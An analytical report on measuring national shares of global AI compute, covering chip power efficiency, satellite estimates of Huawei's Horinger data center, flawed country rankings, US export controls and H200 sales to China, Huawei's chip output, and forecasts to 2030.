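Even a complete record of the power used by AI data centers would not show each country's share of compute, because some chips do much more work per watt than others. Suppose countries A and B each have one AI site with 100 megawatts of IT power (the power that reaches the computing equipment, excluding cooling), but A uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips and B uses Huawei's Ascend 910C.

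Two sites show roughly how much power each chip needs. SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 in Tennessee is the largest known AI data center by IT power, according to Epoch AI. It has about 1.13 million H100e, equal to about 450,000 Blackwells at 2.5 H100e each. Epoch AI put its power at 946 megawatts in September 2026, or about 2.1 kilowatts per chip, including the chip's share of the server and network. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 113,000 Ascend chips on 170 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

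| | A: Nvidia Blackwell | B: Huawei 910C | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 100 MW | 100 MW | 50% |
| Power per chip | 2.1 kW | 1.5 kW | – |
| Number of chips | 48,000 | 67,000 | 58% |
| H100e per chip | 2.5 | 0.76 | – |
| Total compute | 119,000 H100e | 51,000 H100e | 30% |

B has half of the power and more than half of the chips but only 30% of the compute. Each 910C draws less power than a Blackwell, but it does less than a third as much arithmetic.

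Comparing complete systems gives nearly the same result. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of its 910C chips and reaches 300 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits, almost twice the speed of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, according to SemiAnalysis. But it uses about four times as much power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. Huawei's system therefore does slightly less than half as much arithmetic per watt, which would give B just under a third of the compute.

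B would have almost no disadvantage in memory capacity. The Nvidia system uses 10.5 kilowatts per terabyte of memory and Huawei's uses 11.4, so B would have 48% of the memory. A power share is therefore less misleading for work that depends on memory capacity.

Cooling can distort electricity figures further. According to the IEA, it uses about 7% of the electricity at an efficient hyperscale site and over 30% at some less efficient company data centers. All else being equal, such a less efficient data center uses about a third more electricity to run the same computers.

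Inefficient chips could make China's share of AI power larger than its share of AI compute. The customs estimate puts China at about 10% of the world's AI compute, with probably about a third of that from domestic chips. If those chips need 2.4 times as much power per H100e as all other chips, China's share of the power is 14%. If all the chips in China were that inefficient, it would be 21%. The true figure is probably in between, because many of China's imported chips are H20s, which also do little arithmetic for the power they use. Even 21% is below the IEA's 25% for all data centers, so ordinary servers probably explain part of the 25%.

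### Estimating the Horinger site

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the Horinger site has 81,000 H100e, about 7% as much as Colossus 2.

Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution satellite images of the campus, which has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Almost all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment indicates how much computing it can support. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye excluded the North zone, where the buildings have few cooling towers and one has no visible cooling. The type, size and number of cooling units on four buildings in the other zones imply 286 megawatts of IT power.

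Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) then used satellite images to check which buildings were running. One image shows what looks like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have colored "ghosts", which appear when the blades move while the satellite takes the picture. Cars were also parked in front of one building. These signs suggest that three of the four buildings were running by August 2026.

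According to a local government announcement, the fourth building completed an acceptance filing around September 23. The analysts allowed three more months to install servers, so they expect it to open in late December.

The images cannot show how many racks inside are full. Epoch AI assumes about 76% are full, which is the reported rate for the wider Horinger district. This lowers the estimate for all four buildings from 286 megawatts to about 216, of which the three running buildings account for 170.

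The last step is to convert power into chips. If analysts know which chips a site uses, they can divide its IT power by the power each chip needs in a typical server. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a version of this for OpenAI, which mostly uses Nvidia chips. It weights the power needs of each Nvidia model by how many Nvidia sold each year. At Horinger, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that chips take four months to go from sale to operation. They estimated that the first building has a mix of older 910B and newer 910C chips and that the others have only 910Cs, for a total of about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs in the buildings now running.

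The estimate for Horinger is uncertain, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. That is 3% to 12% of Colossus 2, the largest American site, if the estimate for Colossus 2 is exactly right. Assuming full racks would by itself raise Horinger's central estimate from 81,000 to about 107,000 H100e. At 81,000, Horinger would have matched the world record in August 2024, according to Epoch AI's list of record holders.

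Analysts cannot use one rate to convert megawatts to H100e at every site. At Horinger, for example, Epoch AI expects the next building to open in early 2028 with a newer chip, the Ascend 950DT, and to add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100e. That is about 27,000 H100e per 100 megawatts, compared with 48,000 for the buildings now running.

### From one site to a national total

Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main hubs and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it, one run by the data-center company VNET and one by Huawei. If all three have about 81,000 H100e, they hold roughly 11% of the 2.2 million that China's industry ministry counted in June 2026. Most of China's compute must then be in smaller sites, unless the search missed some very large ones or the ministry's total is much too high.

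The 7% therefore understates China's total compute relative to that of the United States. In the customs estimate, China has about 14% as much compute as the United States (10% against 72%). Comparing Horinger with Colossus 2 makes the gap look about twice as large because the United States has more of its compute in giant sites.

Colossus 2 alone has about as much compute as all the chips that Chinese companies had bought legally or made domestically by the end of 2025.

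Adding up known sites gives a minimum for each country's total, but uneven coverage can distort the shares here too. Satellite searches are more likely to find large campuses with visible cooling, and could easily miss a few thousand chips in an ordinary office park.

Site estimates can also help check the sales data. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and Horinger would account for about 11% of them. If the known Ascend sites together needed more chips than Huawei's estimated sales, the sales estimate would be too low. But the assumption about which chips are in the Horinger buildings comes from sales data, so the site and sales estimates are not fully independent.

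### Counting sites

Counting sites is simpler, but it gives a small server room the same weight as Colossus 2. *The IEA Electricity 2024* puts the number of data centers of all kinds worldwide at more than 8,000, with about 33% in the United States, 16% in Europe and close to 10% in China. In the IEA's later data, China accounts for 25% of data-center electricity use, more than twice its share of sites. Either Chinese sites are unusually large or the count misses many of them.

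### The claim that two countries hold 90%

The claim that the United States and China hold 90% of the world's AI compute also seems to come from a count of sites, in *AI Compute Sovereignty* by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), who are at or affiliated with the University of Oxford. The study examined how far countries control the AI compute they use, based on where the data centers are, which country's companies own them and whose chips they contain.

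The study covered nine public cloud providers with about 70% of the market. The researchers recorded the regions where these providers offered AI computing to customers (Keegan, 2025, *Just 32 countries have an AI data center*). A cloud region is a location that customers can choose when they rent computing, and it may include several data centers.

American companies operated 87 of these AI hubs worldwide, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. The American and Chinese companies together account for 126 of the 132 hubs, or 95%, which is consistent with the "more than 90%" in later reports.

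This percentage is based on the nationality of each hub's operator, not the hub's location. It excludes government supercomputers, cloud providers outside the nine, and clusters that companies keep for their own use, such as Meta's. It also doesn't account for the size of each hub. Chinese companies operate 30% of the hubs but own about 5% of the world's AI compute in the sales data, while American companies operate 66% of the hubs and own 80–90% of the compute. If cloud regions followed the same pattern, the average American hub would have about seven times as much compute as the average Chinese one.

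The claim became broader as others repeated it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, specifies that the figure refers to companies and to data centers that other organizations use for AI work. The headline of a blog post, *The US and China control more than 90%* (June 2025), omits both qualifications.

| Version | Who has the 90% | 90% of what |
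|---|---|---|
| Oxford count | American and Chinese companies | AI cloud regions of nine providers |
| ITU | American and Chinese companies | data centers that other organizations use for AI |
| Blog headline | the United States and China | the world's AI data centers |
| Broadest version | the United States and China | the world's AI compute |

The blog post also says that the United States, China and the European Union together control "more than half" of the most powerful facilities, which seems inconsistent with its claim that two of the three control over 90%. The blog post uses "control" for both figures, but in the ITU report "over half" describes which countries have the data centers, and 90% describes which companies operate them.

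People may still repeat the broadest version of the 90% claim partly because the American and Chinese shares in the count of known clusters, 75% and 15%, also add up to 90%. The match is a coincidence, because that count measures computing speed by location. The customs estimate, also by location, gives the two countries only about 82%. Their combined share by ownership is roughly 85–95%. The claim is therefore about right for compute owned by American and Chinese companies, but probably too high for compute located in the two countries.

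## Countries behind the United States and China

No single country is clearly third in AI compute. The European Union is third if counted as one bloc, with a little under 5% of the capacity in known clusters in March 2025. All the countries outside the United States, China and the EU shared about another 5%, so Japan, the United Kingdom, India, South Korea and the Gulf states each had at most a few percent of that capacity.

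Customs records suggest a larger share for countries other than the United States and China, about 18% of the compute added since 2022, but Epoch AI's summary does not break that share down by country.

The newest figure for Europe comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI. It assumes that Europe has roughly 5% of the world's AI compute, down from the 6–7% that analysts reported for early 2025. The forecast measures compute by electric power, which puts China's share at 11.5% and slightly lowers everyone else's. If China's share were about 5%, as in the ownership data, Europe's would be about 5.4%.

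Even so, Europe's share may soon be below 5%. Europe 2031 puts the world's AI data centers at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, growing about 2.2-fold a year, which would bring the total to 66 gigawatts by the end of the year. It projects around 2 gigawatts for Europe by then, or 3%. Its list of European sites leaves out general-purpose data centers that also hold some AI chips, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

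For most individual countries, we can only estimate a minimum based on one large site. Germany's Jupiter, a public supercomputer that opened in June 2025, has about 24,000 H100e, or 0.1% of the world's stock at the end of that year. The 36,000 B200s that ByteDance was deploying in Malaysia equal about 90,000 H100e, or just under 0.5%.

| Country or bloc | Share of world AI compute | Date | Basis |
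|---|---|---|---|
| All except the US and China | about 18% | added from 2022 to 2026 | customs records |
| European Union | just under 5% | March 2025 | known clusters |
| Europe | about 5% | early 2026 | data-center power |
| Germany | at least 0.1% | end of 2025 | one supercomputer |
| Malaysia | at least 0.5%, once installed | 2026 | one company's chips |
| Japan | – | – | – |
| South Korea | – | – | – |
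| India | – | – | – |
| United Arab Emirates | – | – | – |
| Saudi Arabia | – | – | – |

Malaysia's share is especially uncertain because some chips that enter the country may not stay. Juniewicz found a gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records that could represent up to 180,000 H100e, twice the compute of ByteDance's chips in Malaysia.

Third place also depends on what we count. An MUFG chart of installed servers, which the bank treats separately from GPUs, puts the United Kingdom third with 2.7 million, followed by Germany with 2.5 million, Japan with 2.2 million and India with 2.0 million. These differences are small, and the number of servers is a poor guide to the number of AI chips.

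### What one large site does to a small share

A dataset that covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity can greatly exaggerate the effect of one new cluster. If the dataset's total is *T* and a country has a share *s* of it, adding a site of size *c* changes the country's share to

(*sT* + *c*) / (*T* + *c*)

The known clusters in the count totaled about 1.23 million H100 equivalents at 16-bit precision, so a country with a 1% share had about 12,300. If researchers added a site with 100,000 H100s to the count, that country would have 112,300 out of 1.33 million, or 8.4%, which is more than the whole European Union. If the site had 100,000 Blackwells instead, each worth about 2.5 H100s, the country's share would be almost 18%, which is also more than China's.

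The real change would be much smaller, because the world has far more chips than the dataset.

| Total | H100e in total | A 1% share | Share after adding 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters, March 2025 | 1.23 million | 12,300 | 8.4% |
| World, if the dataset covers 20% | 6.2 million | 62,000 | 2.6% |
| World, if the dataset covers 10% | 12.3 million | 123,000 | 1.8% |
| World, end of 2025 | 20 million | 200,000 | 1.5% |

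A country's measured share can jump without any new construction. If researchers found the site a year after it began running, the discovery would raise the country's measured share from 1% to 8.4% without changing its real share. Finding the same site in the United States would raise the measured share only from 75% to 77%.

Jupiter, a real but less extreme example, equals about 2% of the capacity that Pilz and colleagues counted in March 2025, but only about 0.1% of the world's stock of AI compute in December 2025.

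### The ranking that put the United Arab Emirates second

*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by the data-center company TRG Datacenters, gives a very different order. It puts the United States first with 39.7 million H100e, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) second with 23.1 million, Saudi Arabia third, and China seventh with 400,000.

The UAE figure cannot describe chips that were running in 2025, because it is larger than the world total. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of just over 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, and Epoch AI's later data give about 20 million for the end of 2025. TRG Datacenters also credits the UAE with about 188,000 AI chips, so each chip would have to be as fast as 123 H100s to reach the UAE figure.

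The company took its data from Epoch AI's list of clusters, which includes planned sites and labels them as such. The list has six UAE entries above 10,000 H100 equivalents, and none of them are operating. Dividing their listed speeds by the H100's 8-bit speed gives the same total as the ranking.

| Planned site in the UAE | Planned opening | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus, 5 gigawatts | 2030 | 20.2 million |
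| Stargate UAE, 1 gigawatt | 2029 | 2.53 million |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 megawatts | 2026 | 250,000 |
| Three sites by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 | 2025 or undated | 85,000 |
| Total | | 23.1 million |

Some of this is also double counting. Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt project for OpenAI, is part of the 5-gigawatt campus, and its 200-megawatt first phase has a separate entry. Adding all three entries counts the first phase three times and overstates the total by about 2.8 million H100e.

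Epoch AI calls the figure of 20 million H100e for the campus "a very rough estimate", based on the announced power and the completion year. It works out to about 250 watts per H100e, compared with about 840 at Colossus 2. The estimate therefore depends on chips in 2030 doing more than three times as much work per watt. With the chips in Colossus 2, 5 gigawatts would run only about 6 million H100e.

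The American total has the same problem. Planned sites make up roughly 38 million of its 39.7 million, and about half of the total is a single Meta campus that Epoch AI lists as a rumor and rates "Unlikely".

### The ranking with operating systems only

Removing the planned sites greatly changes the order. The last column of the table below gives the totals that Pilz and colleagues calculated for clusters operating in March 2025 in the United States and China, and an upper limit for each of the other countries. The UAE, for example, has eight entries in the ranking, six of which are the planned sites above. The other two have at most about 10,000 H100e each, so according to this dataset the country had no more than about 20,000 in operation. Where subtracting the planned sites from a country's total in the ranking gives a smaller upper limit, the table uses that instead.

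| Country | Rank | H100e in the ranking | H100e in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 39.7 million | 850,000 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 23.1 million | up to 20,000 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3 | 7.2 million | up to 40,000 |
| South Korea | 4 | 5.1 million | up to 100,000 |
| France | 5 | 2.4 million | up to 25,000 |
| India | 6 | 1.2 million | up to 50,000 |
| China | 7 | 400,000 | 110,000 |
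| United Kingdom | 8 | 120,000 | up to 10,000 |
| Finland | 9 | 72,000 | up to 12,000 |
| Germany | 10 | 51,000 | up to 26,000 |

China moves back to second place, and Germany, last in the original ranking, is probably third. Almost all of Germany's 26,000 H100e comes from the Jupiter supercomputer. South Korea, India and Saudi Arabia have higher upper limits than Germany only because each has several small entries that could add up to a larger total. South Korea's 12 small entries would need to average about 8,000 H100e to reach 100,000, which seems unlikely.

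Outside the United States and China, Epoch AI lists only three operating clusters clearly above 10,000 H100 equivalents: a site in Norway with about 16,000 H100s, Switzerland's Alps supercomputer with about 11,000, and Germany's Jupiter. A single new cluster could therefore have put almost any country in third place. The true order could also be different, since the dataset misses most of the world's chips.

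### How the ranking spread

TRG Datacenters does not mention in its article that its totals include planned sites. Voronoi describes 79 million H100e as in operation. That figure matches the sum of the ranking's totals and is about four times the world's stock at the end of 2025.

*How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*, an article from the Indian news outlet NDTV, states that the UAE and Saudi Arabia "rank among the top nations globally in AI compute capacity". It gives no source for this, but the claim matches the ranking. The article also repeats the shares from the cluster count, which leave only 5–6% for all countries outside the United States, China and the EU. In the ranking, however, the UAE has 58% as much compute as the United States, which would be about 44% of the world total if the American share were 75%.

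### How much of the planned capacity has opened

Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe will have opened around 2 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, roughly a tenth of the almost 21 gigawatts expected by 2031. The 2031 figure assumes that companies and governments will build most of what they have announced.

The planned opening dates in Epoch AI's list give a rough idea of how much compute could be running by now in the Gulf and India. In the UAE, sites due by the end of 2026, together with two small undated ones, account for only about 1.5% of the country's 23.1 million H100e in the ranking. Saudi Arabia's share is about 0.6% and India's is about 3% of their own totals. Delays could make the actual amount lower, and projects announced after mid-2025 could make it higher. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-center expansion and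 disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

Adding planned sites to existing ones mixes the stock of chips today with a forecast of chips that may arrive over several years, so the total doesn't describe any particular date. It also favors countries that publicize projects early. The Federal Reserve instead charts existing and planned clusters separately, and it leaves China out of the chart of planned clusters because so little is known about Chinese plans. The 2025 ranking in effect counts most of those unknown plans as zero, which is one reason China ranks seventh.

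The same confusion may affect the 27% coverage figure for Epoch AI's newer database. Liang describes the database's sites as operating or under construction. If the 12 million H100e total includes unfinished sites, the database covered less than 27% of the chips then running.

Plans can still be useful when compared with a forecast of the world total. Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 gigawatts of AI compute worldwide by 2031 and lists gigawatt-scale announcements by country. The last column below shows the share of that total each country would have if it built everything listed for it by then.

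| Country or bloc | Planned or expected capacity | Share of 370 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | almost 21 GW | 5.6% |
| – France alone | 7.8 GW | 2.1% |
| United Arab Emirates | 5 GW | 1.4% |
| India | 5 GW | 1.4% |
| South Korea | 4 GW | 1.1% |
| Canada | 3.6 GW | 1.0% |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 GW | 0.9% |
| Brazil | 2.5 GW | 0.7% |

By these numbers, France would be the third-largest country, although the comparison favors Europe because the forecast counts sites there as small as 10 megawatts. The Abu Dhabi campus makes up about a quarter of all the compute in the 2025 ranking, but 1.4% of the world total expected in 2031.

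## How chip supply changed the shares after 2022

A country's share of AI compute depends on what it already has and how much of the new supply it receives. New supply has mattered more since 2022 because the world's stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to Emberson. At that rate, a country that starts a year with 10% of the stock and receives 4% of the new compute ends the year with about 5.8% of the stock.

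To see why, call the world's stock 1 at the start of the year and *g* at the end. A country starts with a share *s* and receives a fraction *f* of the new compute, which totals *g* − 1. Its share at the end of the year is

(*s* + *f*(*g* − 1)) / *g* = *f* + (*s* − *f*) / *g*

Each year, the gap between a country's share of the stock and its share of new supply shrinks by a factor of *g*. In the example, the gap starts at 6 percentage points and falls to 1.8 after one year and 0.6 after two. Export controls can therefore cut a country's share quickly without removing any of its chips. To keep its share, a country's stock also has to grow by a factor of *g* each year.

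| Growth of the world's stock in a year | Part of the year-end stock that is new | Share after one year | Share after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25-fold | 20% | 8.8% | 7.8% |
| 2.2-fold | 55% | 6.7% | 5.2% |
| 2.6-fold | 62% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| 3.3-fold | 70% | 5.8% | 4.6% |

Global AI compute capacity has grown an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's work. Growth has slowed, and Epoch AI puts it at 2.6-fold for the latest year. The compute that buyers add each quarter grew roughly 6-fold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year after that. If that rate continues, growth in the total stock will also settle near 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's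 next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had not reported any revenue from Rubin by July 2026.

China's share in 2025 fits the formula well. Chinese companies owned about 8% of the world's AI compute at the start of the year. The world then added about 13.3 million H100e, of which Chinese companies legally bought or made about 590,000, or 4.4%. That more than doubled their capacity, but the world's total tripled, so their share fell to 5.5%.

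### Weaker chips for China, 2022 to 2025

The export controls of October 2022 barred Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 to China, but they did little to reduce the arithmetic speed of the chips China could buy. The controls covered chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but kept almost all the speed of the originals at the precisions used for AI. An H800 therefore counts as a full H100e. The slower connections made it harder to train a model on thousands of chips at once, but a share measured in FLOP/s does not account for this difficulty.

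In October 2023, the United States dropped the connection-speed test and set limits based on arithmetic speed, both in total and relative to chip size. This ended sales of the A800 and H800. Nvidia's next chip for China was the much slower H20.

The second set of controls had a much larger effect on China's share. At the average H100 price, the almost $18 billion that China spent on H20s would have bought about 640,000 H100s, instead of the equivalent of 220,000. The difference of 420,000 H100e is about 2% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. (This assumes that Nvidia could have supplied the H100s, which were scarce for much of the period.)

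In April 2025, the United States began to require a license for the H20 as well. Nvidia had sold China H20s equal to about 60,000 H100s in the first months of the year. If sales had continued at that pace, China would have received the equivalent of roughly another 150,000 H100s by December, which would have raised its share by less than one percentage point.

The United States later approved limited H20 exports. But according to IFP, Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20 and another weakened Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 6000D, ostensibly to promote Chinese alternatives. A January 2026 Reuters story in The Standard, *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*, dates the effective block on the H20 to around August 2025. Jensen Huang said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen to zero.

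| Period | Main Nvidia chips legally available to China | H100e per chip | Estimated sales to China, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800, H800 | 0.3 and 1 | 60,000–200,000 |
| 2024 to April 2025 | H20 | 0.15 | 220,000 |
| April to December 2025 | almost none | – | close to zero |
| From December 2025 | H200 | 1 | tens of thousands delivered |

### The H200s of 2026

On December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. McGuire calls it the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for sale there. Each H200 does arithmetic more than six times as fast as an H20.

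Chinese companies had already ordered more than 2 million H200s at about $27,000 each, according to The Standard, but Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock. The United States also capped China's purchases at half the number of chips sold to American customers.

Few of these chips have reached mainland China. In January 2026, Chinese customs agents were told that H200s were not permitted. Later that month, China approved imports of more than 400,000 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to a Reuters report described in *China approves import of high-end Nvidia AI chips after weeks of uncertainty* (Edwards, 2026). But by July, The Information was reporting that approvals might total fewer than 200,000.

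The American side of the trade is unusually well documented because the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the license records in November. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000 from December 2025 through May 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved chips include 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

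The entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Some may also count the same chips twice. In May, The Standard carried a Reuters report that each approved customer could buy up to 75,000 H200s, either from Nvidia or through a distributor. Tencent's 150,000 is exactly twice that limit, so two licenses may cover the same planned purchase.

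The figure of 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong comes from a single Reuters story of November 6, which cites two unnamed people. AsiaOne republished the story in full as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). One source told Reuters that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. The Financial Times separately reported the same number for ByteDance and for Tencent, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*.

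The last column below compares these numbers with the world's likely stock at the end of 2026. If the stock grows 2.6- to 3.3-fold this year from 20 million H100e, it will reach 52 to 66 million.

| Stage | Chips | Share of world stock, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked the US to approve | 3.4 million | 5–7% |
| The US approved | 879,000 | 1.3–1.7% |
| In Hong Kong in November | about 600,000 | 0.9–1.2% |
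| Beijing might approve, as of July | under 200,000 | under 0.4% |
| Delivered, if five companies got 10,000 each | about 50,000 | 0.1% |

(The table treats every chip as an H200, though the license records also cover AMD chips.)

The Chinese government's limits now hold down China's share more than American limits do, at least for the H200. Demand for the chip is strong. One source told Reuters that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland by the end of October, about three times its price a year earlier.

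The delay also makes the 600,000 chips a smaller share of the world's stock. They would have been 3% at the end of 2025, but will be only about 1% at the end of 2026.

Chinese companies could also run the chips in Hong Kong. The Next Web reports that Beijing wants the chips to stay there. They would then count toward China's ownership share, but not toward its location share if an analyst excludes Hong Kong.

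A larger order may be on the way. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. The total list price is over $35 billion, or almost $12,000 per card, about the same as an H20. If each card also matches an H20's arithmetic speed, which is a guess, the order would provide as much computing power as about 450,000 H100s. Beijing could still block the purchase, as it did with the RTX Pro 6000D.

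### Huawei's output

According to Epoch AI, Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as China's largest source of AI compute, at least by rated speed. Huawei produced about 530,000 H100e, nearly nine times the compute in Nvidia's legal sales to China, which had mostly stopped by April.

Epoch AI's *Will Huawei Catch Up to Nvidia by 2030?* projects that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia is on course to make 5.9 million chips, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they would provide less than 4% as much compute. At the end of Epoch AI's range most favorable to Huawei, they would provide 6% as much.

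In this forecast, Huawei's chip count nearly doubles from 800,000 in 2025, but its compute grows by only about two-thirds because its new chip, the Ascend 950, is rated at about half an H100, while the older 910C is rated at almost 0.8. Epoch AI compares the 950 with the H100 at 8-bit precision and the 910C at 16-bit, because the 910C has no built-in support for that 8-bit format. Huawei made the 950's computing dies smaller, probably because large ones too often come out defective at SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer.

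The main limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most leading AI chips. Epoch AI estimates how many chips each source of memory can support in 2026:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
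| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory, and that third supplies roughly two-fifths of the compute. Chinese companies bought most of that memory before US restrictions on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

If Huawei had only Chinese HBM in 2028, it would make about 1 million H100e that year, or about 1% of Nvidia's output. This forecast assumes that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, raises HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, and that Huawei gets 65% of that output by then.

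The forecast that Huawei's output will be 1% of Nvidia's in 2028 leaves out chips without HBM, which are half of Huawei's production this year. If Huawei kept making 750,000 of these chips a year, they would add about 380,000 H100e and raise its 2028 output to only about 1.4% of Nvidia's. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's forecast output in 2028 is somewhat higher, at 3.2% of Nvidia's, again counting only chips with HBM.

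These percentages compare Huawei with Nvidia alone. Nvidia supplies about 60% of the world's AI compute, so 4% of Nvidia's output is a little over 2% of the world's new supply.

### The American buildup

Most of the new supply goes to the United States, which received about 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to the customs estimate. The Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter have more than twice the compute that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in all of 2026.

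The largest sites are growing just as fast. The record for compute in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. It rose from about 100,000 H100e at the first Colossus in September 2024 to more than 1.1 million at Colossus 2.

Financing limits could slow American chip purchases, which would make other countries' shares fall more slowly. Epoch AI calculated in June that capital spending by the five largest American cloud companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. The companies would then have to borrow more, draw on savings or slow their spending.

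China would need about 1.8 to 2.6 million H100e of new compute to keep its 5.5% share through 2026. The next table starts from the 1.11 million H100e that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 and adds the sources above one at a time. It excludes smuggled and rented chips and counts everything Huawei makes as sold.

| Added during 2026 | China's total, H100e | Share if the world has 52 million | Share if the world has 66 million |
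|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output | 1.99 million | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Plus other Chinese designers | 2.21 million | 4.3% | 3.3% |
| Plus 600,000 H200s | 2.81 million | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| Plus 3 million RTX Pro 5500s | 3.26 million | 6.3% | 4.9% |

The second row is based on Epoch AI's assumption that Huawei makes 80% of China's domestic AI compute. China's share is likely to fall again in 2026 unless Beijing allows in both the H200s and the graphics cards. Even then, the share would rise only if world growth is near the low end.

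### The November 2026 rule

The November 2026 rule on remote access mainly affects chips that Chinese companies rent. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments (BIS 2026).

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that the rule requires a supplier to have a license to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold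 equals about 760 H100s. Tencent's contract for 15,000 B200s in Japan is about 50 times the threshold.

Data centers that already exceed the threshold have 90 days from November 19 to get a license, or they "face future export restrictions".

This part of the rule could greatly reduce the compute Chinese companies can use, though it does not directly change who owns the chips or where they are. At the end of 2025, these companies could use 12–14% of the world's compute. Without rented chips, they would have had about 9%.

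Other parts of the rule could change the ownership and location shares. The new license requirement for shipments to Malaysia and four other countries has an exception for US-based companies, so American companies could own a larger share of the chips there. The rule also makes it harder for some chip designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories, which may limit China's domestic supply.

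### Forecasts to 2030

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on December 2, 2026, is the most serious challenge to the view that China will keep falling behind. In it, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. In one scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud companies. In the other, it strictly enforces the limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses.

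The table gives the American lead in each scenario. The percentages are China's approximate share of world compute if the United States has 70%.

| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, weak growth in Chinese chipmaking | 2030, strong growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American companies | 7 times (10%) | 5 times (14%) | 3 times (23%) |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times (6%) | 17 times (4%) | 5 times (14%) |

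Policy makes a large difference in 2027, but by 2030 much depends on how many chips China can make itself. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between the two scenarios is most likely.

Rhodium Group and Epoch AI disagree partly because they count different chips. Epoch AI's 1% covers only chips that Huawei makes with Chinese HBM, while Rhodium Group also counts imported and rented chips. The strict scenario is more comparable to Epoch AI's figure because it assumes most foreign supply is gone.

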